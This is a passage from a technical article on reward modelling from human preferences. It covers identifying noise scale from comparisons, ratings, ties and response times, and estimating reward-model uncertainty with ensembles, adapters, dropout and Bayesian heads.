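The fixed ranges set a scale for the standard deviation, which labels that record only the winner don't provide. But using them assumes that "significantly better" means roughly the same thing to every annotator.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the graded labels, because Zhang and colleagues did not test them separately from a second change. The better model also allowed the rewards of the two responses to be correlated during training, more strongly when more annotators had called a tie. The winners-only model was also a weak baseline and may have trained badly. Its accuracy on MultiPref was barely above chance, but when Siththaranjan and colleagues used the same loss in their own experiments, their model was as accurate as an ordinary reward model (68.4% against 68.2% on helpfulness).

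The classifier predicts the share of annotators who would give a response each rating from 1 to 5. Its divisiveness score multiplies the predicted probability of a 1 by that of a 5. This method requires separate ratings of each response, which MultiPref doesn't have. The classifier had the highest AUROC, but the test set contains only about 75 strongly divisive pairs if their share is the same as in the full dataset. In that case, the standard error is about 0.04, so the classifier's lead over the graded mean-and-variance model could be due to chance. The advantage of both models over Bradley-Terry is less likely to be due to chance, though an AUROC of 0.6 is still far too low for reliable detection.

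### What several ratings per response leave open

HelpSteer2's individual ratings are about the best training data that any of these designs has used. When three to five people rate the same response, the spread of their ratings is disagreement among the raters, not model error. A developer who wants a distributional reward model should collect labels like these, because with only one label per response, the width of the predicted distribution has no clear meaning in any of the designs.

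But even a classifier trained on many ratings per response can confuse annotator disagreement with its own uncertainty when it predicts the distribution for a new response. Suppose every annotator would give an explanation of the tax rule a 5 if it is correct and a 1 if it is wrong, and the model can't tell which it is. The KL loss is lowest when the model predicts the average of the two possible distributions, so it outputs a 50% chance of a 1 and a 50% chance of a 5. It would output the same distribution for a poem that half of annotators love and half hate. Both responses get a divisiveness score of 0.25, the highest possible, although annotators would be unanimous about the tax explanation.

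## What comparisons cannot identify, and what extra data can

Even with unlimited labels on every pair of responses, comparisons identify only the ratio of the reward margin to the noise scale. A 55% vote can therefore mean that two responses are almost equally good, or that one is much better but people's judgments on that question are very noisy. This limit is separate from the one set by having a single label per comparison, and removing it requires a different kind of data, such as ratings, ties or response times.

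### Why the scale drops out

When each response has its own mean reward $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, Thurstone's model gives the preference probability

$$p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right).$$

Doubling every mean and every standard deviation doubles the top and bottom of the fraction, so $p$ stays the same. Adding a constant to both means also leaves $p$ unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) states these two facts as a proposition. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely, so comparisons cannot identify the zero point or the unit of reward.

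A single missing unit for the whole dataset would be harmless, like not knowing whether a map is in miles or kilometres. But annotators compare responses to the same prompt, never across prompts, so the unit can be different for each prompt. Let $q(x)$ be the noise scale for prompt $x$, so that

$$p=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{q(x)}\right).$$

A 55% vote means the margin is 0.2 times the noise scale. The margin could be 0.2 with a noise scale of 1, as with two similar replies to a greeting. It could also be 2 with a noise scale of 10, as with two answers about medieval contract law, one of them much better in ways that few annotators notice.

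Comparisons contain some information about which responses to a prompt are noisier than others, but extracting it takes more responses per prompt than most datasets have. After a developer picks a zero and a unit, $n$ responses have $2n-2$ unknown means and standard deviations, and comparisons between them supply $n(n-1)/2$ probabilities. Two responses give one probability for two unknowns, and three responses give three probabilities for four unknowns. It takes four responses to have as many probabilities as unknowns, and each of the six pairs needs many labels to estimate its probability. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) examined HelpSteer2 training data in which all but one of 6,765 prompts had a single pair of responses. A neural network trained on such data still outputs a standard deviation for every response,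 but it does so by treating similar prompts alike.

### When the missing scale matters

The ratio is enough for many purposes. It determines the preference probability, and therefore the choice randomness $p(1-p)$. Best-of-N sampling needs only the order of the responses, which doesn't depend on the unit, even if the system ranks them by a cautious score such as $\mu-s$.

Reinforcement learning does depend on the scale. The language model that best trades off average reward against a KL penalty with weight $\beta$ multiplies the starting odds between two responses by $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, a margin of 0.2 multiplies the odds by 1.2 and a margin of 2 multiplies them by 7.4. Bradley-Terry sets the noise scale to 1 everywhere, so the odds would be multiplied by 1.2 for both the greeting and the contract-law question. Comparing predicted standard deviations across prompts, for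 example to find the most divisive responses in a dataset, also requires a common scale.

### Annotators with different noise scales

Economists have long known that assumptions about noise can affect what choice data seem to show. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites a dataset that Buschena and Zilberman analysed in 2000. Buschena and Zilberman found that alternatives to expected utility theory fit the data better than the theory itself when they assumed constant noise, but not when they let the noise vary.

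One response is to model the noise scale explicitly. In 2010 Fiebig, Keane, Louviere and Wasi published a choice model in which people can differ both in their tastes and in how noisily they choose. The part about noise is known as the scale heterogeneity model. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, apply it to reward learning. In their version, annotator $i$ prefers the first response with probability

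$$p_i=\sigma\big(k_i\,(r_1-r_2)\big),$$

where $k_i$ is the inverse of the annotator's noise scale. Liu and colleagues call it rationality. A negative $k_i$ describes someone who tends to pick the worse response.

Comparing groups on the same pair of responses identifies their relative noise. Suppose one group picks the better response 73% of the time and another picks it 88% of the time. Their log-odds are about 1 and 2, so $k$ is twice as large for the more consistent group, whatever their shared reward margin is. The overall scale is still unidentified, because doubling every $k_i$ and halving every reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Liu and colleagues set the scale by making $k_i$ a weighted sum of annotator traits and fixing one trait's weight at 1.

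They assume that the reward is also a weighted sum of features taken from a frozen language model. The loss is then convex in either the reward weights or the trait weights when the other set is held constant, but not in both together. Their algorithm alternates gradient steps between the two sets. They prove that it converges to the true weights if it starts close enough to them and the two sets interact only weakly. The squared error then shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of comparisons.

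They fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, whose 1,500 participants come from 75 countries. Relative to the baseline group for each trait, $k$ was 0.28 higher for people aged 55–64, 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models, and 0.08 lower for people unsure whether they had used one directly. Fluent English made almost no difference (0.009). All these confidence intervals exclude zero, but they are probably too narrow because they were calculated as if the comparisons were independent, even though each participant supplied about 28 of them.

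Interpreting $k$ as rationality assumes everyone shares the same reward. Fiebig and colleagues also let tastes vary, but this version does not. Suppose most annotators pick the better of two responses 88% of the time, and a minority group is just as consistent but has the opposite taste on one pair in five. The minority agrees with the shared reward $0.8\times0.88+0.2\times0.12=73\%$ of the time, so the fitted model would give it about half the $k$ of everyone else. A higher $k$ for older participants could therefore mean that they are more careful annotators or that their tastes are closer to the average.

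Liu and colleagues also used their confidence intervals in best-of-N sampling, choosing the response with the highest lower bound on its reward. In 17 of 20 settings, a separate reward model scored these responses higher than those with the highest estimated reward, usually by 2% or less. Both methods used the same learned reward, so the comparison tests the confidence intervals and not the scale heterogeneity model.

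### A noise scale for each prompt

Khorasani and colleagues let the noise scale depend on the prompt instead of the annotator. They use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its implicit reward for a response is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model.

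Their data include preference strengths from 1 to 3, which they convert into a required margin $m$, so that a strongly preferred response should win by more. In the version they analyse most, the number that enters the logistic loss is

$$t=\frac{(r^+-r^-)-m}{q(x)},$$

where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. The required margins are in units of reward, which is what makes it possible to recover $q$.

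For example, suppose annotators prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $a$ to $c$, all with a required margin of 1, and we somehow know that the three values of $t$ are 0.5, 1 and 2. The reward difference from $a$ to $b$ plus the one from $b$ to $c$ must equal the one from $a$ to $c$. Adding the first two values of $t$ and subtracting the third therefore cancels the rewards and leaves

$$0.5+1-2=-\frac{1+1-1}{q},$$

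which gives $q=2$. Khorasani and colleagues prove the general condition. The values of $t$ determine $q$ unless one could assign a number to each response such that the differences between these numbers reproduce all the required margins. With a single comparison between two different responses, such an assignment always exists. Two comparisons of the same pair rule it out if they have the same winner but different required margins, because the difference between two numbers can't equal both.

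Excluding records that compare a response with itself, no HelpSteer2 prompt meets the condition, and only 12 of the 22,756 HelpSteer3 prompts do. The theorem also assumes the values of $t$ are known, but annotators give only the winner and how strongly they prefer it. The method therefore can't estimate each prompt's noise scale separately. Instead, it trains one small network to predict $q$ from the prompt, keeps the output between 0.5 and 2, and fits the network to the rewards of five auxiliary language models, each tested on prompts it was not trained on.

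This network can learn variation in $q$ that has nothing to do with people. Khorasani and colleagues show that a prompt can get a larger $q$ just because its responses vary more in length, so they divide each response's implicit reward by its length. In another of their examples, two prompts with identical data get different noise scales because that lowers the loss. They say the fitted scale may reflect the auxiliary models' errors as well as annotators' uncertainty.

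The fitted scale still seems useful for training, though that doesn't show that it measures human noise. In a test on 800 prompts with an 8-billion-parameter model, responses from the length-normalised method beat those from ordinary DPO 65.3% of the time, compared with 56.6% when $q$ was fixed at 1. Another reward model, Skywork, judged the responses, and each method had only one training run.

### Two thresholds for each response

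Fang and colleagues get the missing unit from labels, which they call anchors, on individual responses. Each anchor records whether a response's utility, which varies between judgements, exceeds a fixed threshold. Two thresholds $\tau_1<\tau_2$ sort responses into three classes, such as bad, normal and good.

Under the Gaussian model, a response passes threshold $\tau_k$ with probability

$$q_k=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-\tau_k}{s}\right).$$

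Let $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, which is the number of standard deviations by which the mean exceeds the threshold. Then $\mu-\tau_1=s\,z_1$ and $\mu-\tau_2=s\,z_2$. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the mean, so

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+s\,z_1.$$

This proves that two thresholds are enough. The solution is unique because a Gaussian always has some probability between the thresholds, so $z_1$ and $z_2$ can't be equal.

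Suppose the thresholds are at −1 and 1, and a response passes them with probabilities 0.933 and 0.309. The corresponding $z$ values are 1.5 and −0.5, so the standard deviation is $2/2=1$ and the mean is $-1+1.5=0.5$. Another response that passes with probabilities 0.691 and 0.434 also has a mean of 0.5, but its standard deviation is 3. In a forced choice between the two, each response would win 50% of the time, so we couldn't use the result to tell that their standard deviations differ.

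The proof doesn't use comparisons, so they can be used to check the fitted distributions. Two other assumptions are harder to check. One is that the thresholds mean the same thing on every prompt. If people adjust their idea of a good response to the difficulty of the question, each prompt again has its own unit. The other is the Gaussian shape, which can't be tested with only two probabilities per response. For a poem that half of readers rate at 3 and half at −3, both probabilities are 0.5, and the formula divides by zero. A third threshold would expose the problem.

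The thresholds also need to be far enough apart that they don't provide nearly the same information, but not so extreme that almost every response falls on the same side. With 100 independent judgements of the first response in the example, the standard error of its estimated standard deviation would be about 0.11.

The training loss combines both kinds of data:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{anchor}}.$$

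The preference term is the cross-entropy between the predicted probability and the soft label. The anchor term is the cross-entropy over the three classes, whose predicted probabilities are $1-q_1$, $q_1-q_2$ and $q_2$. In the language-model experiments, $\lambda$ was 0.1. Fang and colleagues also prove that the estimated means and standard deviations converge to the true ones as both datasets grow, at a rate that depends on the size of the smaller dataset.

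In a simulation with known means and standard deviations, the method recovered both, but a Gaussian model trained only on comparisons did not. The method still outperformed that model when 40% of the anchor labels were wrong. However, the simulated anchors came from the same utility distributions that generated the votes, and the experiments on real data had no such anchors.

### Results on four datasets

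Those experiments used MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. The votes in PersonalLLM come from ten reward models, not from people. In all four datasets, Fang and colleagues counted ties as half a vote for each side and discarded pairs whose votes were evenly split. Those pairs are among the most informative about disagreement.

They made anchor labels from the scores of a Skywork reward model and from the ratings of two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of each source's scores. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for reward models with 1 billion parameters.

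| Training data | Bradley-Terry | Gaussian, no anchors | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek Pro anchors | DeepSeek Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 70.3% |

Anchors usually helped, but the large gains were on MultiPref, where the models without anchors did worse than guessing. Among the 8-billion-parameter models trained on HelpSteer2, the best anchored model reached 88.8%, compared with 88.2% for the Gaussian model without anchors. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human votes, Skywork anchors improved on Bradley-Terry by at most 1.3 percentage points for the 1-billion-parameter models.

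Fixing the unit of reward can't by itself explain better accuracy, because accuracy and cross-entropy depend only on the predicted preference probabilities, which don't change with the unit. More likely, the anchors add information about quality from the scoring model. The Skywork anchor source scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself, far above any of the models in the table. Training a Bradley-Terry model with the same anchor labels would show how much of the gain comes from this extra information, but none of the baselines received it.

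Anchored models also did better in best-of-N sampling, but the same objection applies, because the order of responses to a prompt doesn't depend on the unit. The objection is weaker for reinforcement learning, which does use the unit. There the anchored models kept performing well throughout training, while the Gaussian model without anchors soon got worse as the language model learned to exploit its errors. Here too the judge was another reward model, UltraRM-13b.

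### Whose variation the anchors measure

The formula for $s$ requires the probability that a response passes each threshold when different people judge it, or when the same person judges it on different occasions. A reward model such as Skywork always gives the same response the same score, so a response either always passes a given threshold or never does. A large enough network could learn these outcomes perfectly, and the anchor loss would then push every standard deviation towards zero, no matter how much people disagreed.

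In practice, the standard deviations stay above zero because the network can't predict Skywork's scores exactly. Suppose the network treats 100 explanations of a tax rule as interchangeable, but Skywork puts 30 of them in the top class and 30 in the bottom. The anchor loss then favours a wide distribution for all 100. That width reflects the network's ignorance of Skywork's scores and doesn't measure anything about human annotators. Human votes also affect the learned standard deviation through the preference loss, so it mixes their influence with the network's ignorance.

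Fang and colleagues report that predicted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated without anchors and less so with them, and they interpret the weaker correlation as a sign that anchors separate quality from uncertainty. But nobody knows the true correlation, which could be strong if good responses divide people less than bad ones do.

These objections apply to the anchor labels used in the experiments, not to the method. Fang and colleagues list human annotators as a possible source of labels, and HelpSteer2's individual ratings would already suffice. The share of raters who gave a response at least 3 and the share who gave it at least 4 can serve as the two probabilities. Developers can use the shares at the other rating cutoffs to check whether the distribution is Gaussian. Harsh and lenient raters would still inflate the standard deviation, but developers could reduce this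 effect by subtracting each rater's estimated average from their ratings.

### Other data that could fix the scale

Each kind of extra data works only because some quantity stays the same across prompts or people.

| Extra data | What it can identify | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator traits | How noisy one group is relative to another | All groups share one reward |
| Two thresholds per response, judged by people | Mean and standard deviation of each response | Utility is Gaussian and the thresholds mean the same on every prompt |
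| Strength labels | Margin and noise scale of a comparison | "Much better" means the same difference in reward on every prompt |
| Ties | Margin and noise scale of a comparison | People call a tie below the same difference on every prompt |
| Response times | Average margin in a mixed population | Everyone needs equally strong evidence to choose, and the time measured is spent deciding |

### Strength labels and ties

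Return to the two ways of getting a 55% vote. Suppose annotators call a tie when the difference they perceive is below 0.5, and say "much better" when it is above 2. The logistic model then predicts the following labels:

| | Margin 0.2, noise scale 1 | Margin 2, noise scale 10 |
|---|---|---|
| First response wins a forced choice | 55% | 55% |
| Tie | 24% | 2% |
| First response much better | 14% | 50% |
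| Second response much better | 10% | 40% |

Either the ties or the strong preferences alone would distinguish the cases. With boundaries at 2 and −2, the log-odds of the two "much better" shares add up to $-4/q$. These log-odds are −1.8 and −2.2 for the greeting, so $q=1$, and 0 and −0.4 for the contract-law question, so $q=10$.

This works only if the boundaries are fixed in units of reward. But annotators might say "much better" when they feel sure, which would make the boundary proportional to the noise scale. The probability of a "much better" label would then depend only on the ratio of margin to noise, so strength labels would identify no more than the winners alone do. The same is true if the boundaries can vary freely from prompt to prompt, as Khorasani and colleagues note.

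Khorasani and colleagues also tested whether strength labels carry information. In HelpSteer3, they set aside one annotator's judgement of a pair and looked at cases where all the others agreed on the winner. When the average strength of the others' labels was 1.5 or less, the remaining annotator agreed with them 96.4% of the time. When it was higher, agreement was 100%, over more than 3,900 judgements. Perfect agreement is so unusual in preference data that the released dataset has probably lost some dissenting labels. In any case, the test can't show whether a strong label means a large margin or a large margin relative to the noise, as they acknowledge.

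Ties raise a similar difficulty, because an annotator might call a tie when two responses are equally good, when the difference is hard to judge, or when neither seems worth the effort. Rao and Kupper added a tie threshold to Bradley-Terry in 1967 but kept the noise scale fixed. A model with one threshold for all prompts could instead use the share of ties to identify the noise scale. Developers often discard ties, however. Khorasani and colleagues removed them before training, which eliminated 22% of the HelpSteer2 comparisons.

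### Response times

Without assumptions about the shape of the noise, a majority for one option doesn't even show that its average utility is higher. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues address this problem using the fact that people usually decide faster when the difference between two options is larger.

In one example, a person chooses between one unit of money for sure and a 1-in-20 chance of 20 units. Their attitude to risk varies at random, and they choose the sure payment 60% of the time. But the lottery has the higher average utility, by 0.05, because when they choose it, they prefer it by a wide margin. Anyone who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly conclude that the sure payment has the higher average utility.

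Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that a majority choice reveals the higher average utility if, at every point in time, people have so far chosen it at least as often as the alternative. The result assumes only that larger utility differences produce faster choices. In the lottery example, the largest differences all favour the lottery, so the fastest choices would too, and the condition fails for the sure payment, which is the majority choice. The condition can't establish that the lottery is better, because it can only confirm a majority choice. It also doesn't measure how large the difference is.

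Measuring the size of the margin takes a more specific model. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, evidence accumulates at a rate $v$, the utility difference, with random fluctuations on top. The person chooses when the total reaches $b$ or $-b$. The first response wins with probability $\sigma(2bv)$, which is Bradley-Terry again. At the moment of choice the total is $b$ or $-b$, so its average is $b(2p-1)$. This must equal $v$ times the average response time $\bar T$, and therefore

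$$\frac{v}{b}=\frac{2p-1}{\bar T}.$$

Choices identify the product of $v$ and $b$, and response times identify their ratio, so together they identify both $v$ and $b$. For example, a 55% vote could come from $v=0.1$ and $b=1$, with an average response time of about 1, or from $v=0.2$ and $b=0.5$, with an average response time of about 0.25.

However, this calculation fixes the size of the random fluctuations at 1. Doubling the fluctuations along with $v$ and $b$ would leave every choice and every response time unchanged. The data therefore still cannot identify the overall scale, and we must still assume that some quantity is the same for all prompts.

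*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) assumes that everyone has the same $b$ and the same fluctuations, but lets people's utility differences vary in any way within known limits. The paper compares this assumption to a common noise scale in Bradley-Terry. The method therefore can't distinguish a noisy question from a close one, but it can measure strength of preference in a mixed population.

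In the earlier population, 60% of annotators prefer response A by 1 and 40% prefer B by 10, an average of 3.4 in B's favour. With $b=1$, A still wins 53% of the votes. Annotators who prefer B take 0.10 units of time on average, while those who prefer A take 0.76. Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time, larger for faster choices, that makes the weighted average of the choices equal the average utility difference. The method works even if every annotator is anonymous and answers only once. They estimate $b$ from the same data, using a formula that depends mainly on the fastest responses. On simulated data and on a dataset of choices between earlier and later payments, the method did about as well as one that was given $b$ in advance, while estimates from choices alone remained biased.

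Two other papers use response times for similar purposes. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model given only a few winners as examples can't always adapt to a new type of person, and that adding response times removes this obstacle if $b$ is known. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times as a proxy for preference strength when training reward models.

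These methods will be harder to apply to AI responses than to payments. At 240 words a minute, a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer together take about 100 seconds to read, and differences in reading speed could easily be larger than differences in decision time. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjusting for time not spent deciding, but people probably start to decide while they read. Careless annotators are a worse problem. Someone who clicks after two seconds without reading looks like someone with a very strong preference, and the estimate of $b$ relies specifically on fast responses.

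Standard preference datasets don't record response times, according to Echenique and colleagues, though doing so would cost almost nothing. Annotation software could show the responses one at a time, log how long each stays on the screen, and start a separate clock once the annotator has opened both. It would be best to start with short responses, because reading them takes up less of the total time.

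## Estimating what the reward model does not know

Ratings, ties and response times help measure how randomly people choose, but they don't show how well a reward model has learned people's preferences. To estimate model ignorance, developers usually get several plausible predictions for the same comparison and measure how much they differ. They can train several reward models, vary part of a single model, or calculate which other weights would have fitted the training data about as well. All of these methods miss errors that the predictions share.

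### Reading the disagreement

Suppose developers train an ensemble of five reward models that differ only in their random seeds. On a pair of birthday poems, the five members predict preference probabilities of 0.52, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.48. On a pair of tax explanations, they predict 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5. Both sets average 0.5, but the members disagree widely only on the tax explanations.

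If we treat the five predictions as equally likely values of $p$, the earlier formulas apply. The variance of the predictions is model ignorance, and the average of $p(1-p)$ is choice randomness.

| | Poems | Tax explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model ignorance (variance) | 0.0002 | 0.10 |
| Choice randomness (variance) | 0.2498 | 0.15 |
| Model ignorance (entropy) | 0.0006 bits | 0.32 bits |
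| Choice randomness (entropy) | 0.9994 bits | 0.68 bits |

Small ensembles give rough estimates. If the members' predictions follow a normal distribution, their calculated standard deviation has a typical error of about 50% with three members, 35% with five, and 16% with twenty.

### The offset trap

Many methods measure disagreement on rewards instead of probabilities, which can be misleading. Suppose one ensemble member scores two responses 3 and 1, and another scores them 8 and 6. Both margins are 2, so both members predict a 0.88 probability that the first response is preferred, yet their rewards for each response differ by 5 points. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to the lack of a fixed zero point in Bradley-Terry rewards, which means that each member's rewards for a prompt can be shifted by a different constant.

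The resulting error can be large. *RewardUQ* turns each reward into an interval, the ensemble's mean plus or minus a multiple of its standard deviation. It then computes the highest plausible preference probability from the top of the first response's interval and the bottom of the second's. In this example, each reward has a standard deviation of 3.5. With a multiple of 2, the margin ranges from −12 to 16 and the probability from almost 0 to almost 1, even though both ensemble members predict 0.88.

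To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty on $(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-))^2$ to the loss, which pulls the average of the two rewards in each training pair towards zero. Both members in the example would then give 1 and −1. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and calls it a crucial step that developers often overlook. But the penalty applies only to training prompts, so offsets could reappear on new ones. Measuring disagreement on margins is safer because any offset cancels.

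Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured both. They trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, then calculated the variance across the ten for each pair in RewardBench. The table shows the averages.

| Category | Variance of the preferred response's reward | Variance of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
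| Chat Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

The ten models disagree least on Chat in their rewards but most in their margins. On Reasoning, nearly all of the apparent disagreement came from offsets.

Comparing the ensemble members' predicted probabilities is better still. Two members with margins of 6 and 8 differ by 2 points, but they predict nearly the same probability, 0.998 and 0.9997. Reward models usually get nearly all the Chat pairs right, so some of the margin variance there may barely affect the predicted probabilities.

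### Full ensembles

To build a full ensemble, developers copy a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with a randomly initialized one that outputs a reward, and fine-tune all the parameters on the comparisons. They repeat this with a new seed for each member. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) also varied the data. For each member, it randomly gave each comparison a weight of 0 or 2, with equal probability, and kept those weights fixed throughout training.

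The compute and storage an ensemble needs grow in proportion to its number of members. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten separate reward models built on a language model with 2 billion parameters take up about 90 GB. To vary the pretraining as well, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. Few developers could afford to do this with a large modern model.

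### Small heads and adapters

An ensemble takes less compute if its members share one frozen language model. The language model processes the prompt and response once and produces an embedding $z$, a list of numbers. Several small networks, called heads, each turn $z$ into a reward. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units. If $z$ has 2,560 numbers, the 20 heads together have about 7 million weights, less than 0.2% of the number in a 4-billion-parameter model.

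Heads that learn from the same embeddings and the same labels can easily end up alike. *RewardUQ* therefore trains head $k$, which has $d$ weights $\theta_k$, with the loss

$$\mathcal L_{\text{BT}}(\theta_k)+\frac{\lambda}{d}\,\lVert\theta_k-\theta_k^{\text{init}}\rVert^2+\gamma\;\mathbb{E}\big[(r_k^{+}+r_k^{-})^2\big].$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss and the last is the centring penalty. The middle term pulls each head back towards its own random starting point. The heads agree when the data favour a particular prediction strongly enough to overcome this pull, but they stay near their different starting points and disagree when the data provide no evidence.

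*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar effect with 100 heads on a 9-billion-parameter model. Each head sums a fixed random network and a trainable one. Training can cancel out the random part on familiar inputs, but much of it remains on unfamiliar ones. The heads add well under 5% to the parameter count.

Frozen embeddings limit what any head can learn, because no head can use a distinction that $z$ doesn't contain. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) relaxes this limit. It keeps each large weight matrix in the language model frozen and adds a trainable correction, the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 2,560 rows and columns, a correction of rank 16 has 1.25% as many weights as the original. *RewardUQ* trains eight sets of these corrections, called adapters. The adapters need little storage, but each prediction requires eight passes through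 the language model.

### Dropout at prediction time

Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally disable dropout after training. If they leave it on and repeat the same prediction, the answers vary slightly because different units are off each time, and developers can use the spread of those answers to estimate the model's ignorance.

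*RewardUQ* does this with the implicit reward of a language model trained by DPO. The dropout comes just before the output layer, so only that layer has to run again for each of the 20 patterns.

The method needs only one training run, but its spread has a doubtful connection to how much the model has learned. Take a linear reward head with weights $w_j$ and dropout rate $q$. Across random patterns, the reward margin has variance

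$$\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_j w_j^2\,(z_{1j}-z_{2j})^2 .$$

The number of training comparisons doesn't appear in this formula. A weight learned from 100,000 comparisons contributes as much to the spread as an equally large weight learned from ten. With the same weights, raising $q$ from 1% to 10%, the range that *RewardUQ* searched, would more than triple the standard deviation.

### A Bayesian linear head

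With a linear head on a frozen language model, developers can calculate the uncertainty without training an ensemble. The reward is $r=\theta^\top z$. Each weight in $\theta$ has an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$. The most probable weights given the data minimise the total Bradley-Terry loss plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$.

The Laplace approximation then fits a Gaussian distribution around those weights, using the curvature of the loss. If the loss rises steeply when the weights move, the data rule out most alternatives and the distribution is narrow. Write $d_n=z_n^+-z_n^-$ for the difference between the two embeddings in training comparison $n$, and $p_n$ for its predicted probability. The posterior covariance of the weights is $H^{-1}$, where

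$$H=\lambda I+\sum_n p_n(1-p_n)\,d_n d_n^\top .$$

For a new comparison with embedding difference $d$, the variance of the reward margin is

$$\mathrm{Var}(r_1-r_2)=d^\top H^{-1}d .$$

Suppose $\lambda=1$, and 96 training comparisons differ by one unit along a direction that separates funny poems from tender ones. Their predictions are near 50%, so each adds about 0.25 to $H$ in that direction. Together with $\lambda$, they bring the total to about 25. The margin of a new pair that differs by one unit in that direction then has a variance of about $1/25$ and a standard deviation of about 0.2. If the expected margin is 0, one standard deviation either way gives probabilities from 0.45 to 0.55. Suppose also that no training comparison differs along the direction that separates two tax explanations. For a one-unit difference in that direction, the standard deviation is still 1, and the same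 calculation gives probabilities from 0.27 to 0.73.

*RewardUQ* weakens this method by leaving out the factors $p_n(1-p_n)$, as some earlier work did, so that new labels can update $H$ with little compute. These factors never exceed 0.25, so omitting them gives each comparison at least four times the weight it should have. In the poem example, this lowers the standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.10.

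It also calculates the uncertainty of each reward separately, as $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$, which brings back the offset trap. Any part of the embedding that both responses share, such as the topic of the prompt, cancels in every $d_n$, so the data never reduce the uncertainty about its weight. That uncertainty would also cancel in a new comparison, so the variance of the margin is the better measure.

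The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What developers train | Work per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble of $K$ members | $K$ language models | $K$ passes |
| $K$ small heads | $K$ small networks | One pass, then $K$ small networks |
| $K$ adapters | $K$ sets of small corrections | $K$ passes |
| Dropout with $K$ patterns | One model | One pass, with the last layer repeated $K$ times |
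| Bayesian linear head | One linear layer | One pass and a matrix product |

### Ensembles of distributional reward models

An ensemble can also consist of reward models that each output a distribution. Lou and colleagues train three copies of theirs, with different seeds, initial heads and batches of data. They define two measures of uncertainty:

$$u_1=\max_{i,j}\big(r^{(i)}-r^{(j)}\big),\qquad u_2=\max_i\lVert\Sigma^{(i)}\rVert_F .$$

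The first measure is the largest gap between two members' rewards. The second combines the variances each member predicts for the rated qualities into one number per member, then takes the largest of these numbers. If there is only one quality, each member's number is the variance it predicts for that quality.

Suppose all three members give a response a mean reward of 2 and a variance of 4. Then $u_1=0$ and $u_2=4$, which suggests that people differ about the response and that the members agree on how much. For another response, the members give mean rewards of −1, 2 and 5, each with a variance of 0.5, so $u_1=6$ and $u_2=0.5$.

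A high $u_2$ is ambiguous because a predicted variance can reflect a member's own errors as well as disagreement between people. Lou and colleagues take the measure from earlier work on reinforcement learning and intend it to capture both kinds of uncertainty. Combining them is reasonable for flagging responses whose rewards shouldn't be trusted, but a developer can't tell from the result whether more data would help.

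Using $u_1$ for model ignorance is sounder, provided it is computed from the members' mean rewards rather than random draws from their distributions. These models learn from ratings, which have a fixed zero point, so arbitrary offsets between members aren't a problem. But $u_1$ is the largest gap between members, so it grows with the size of the ensemble. For normally distributed rewards, it averages 1.7 standard deviations with three members and 3.1 with ten, so a threshold chosen for one ensemble will be too low for a larger one.

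The law of total variance gives a cleaner split. The variance of the members' means estimates ignorance, and the average of their predicted variances estimates choice randomness plus any errors included in those variances. For the second response, the two estimates are 6 and 0.5.

### RewardUQ's comparison

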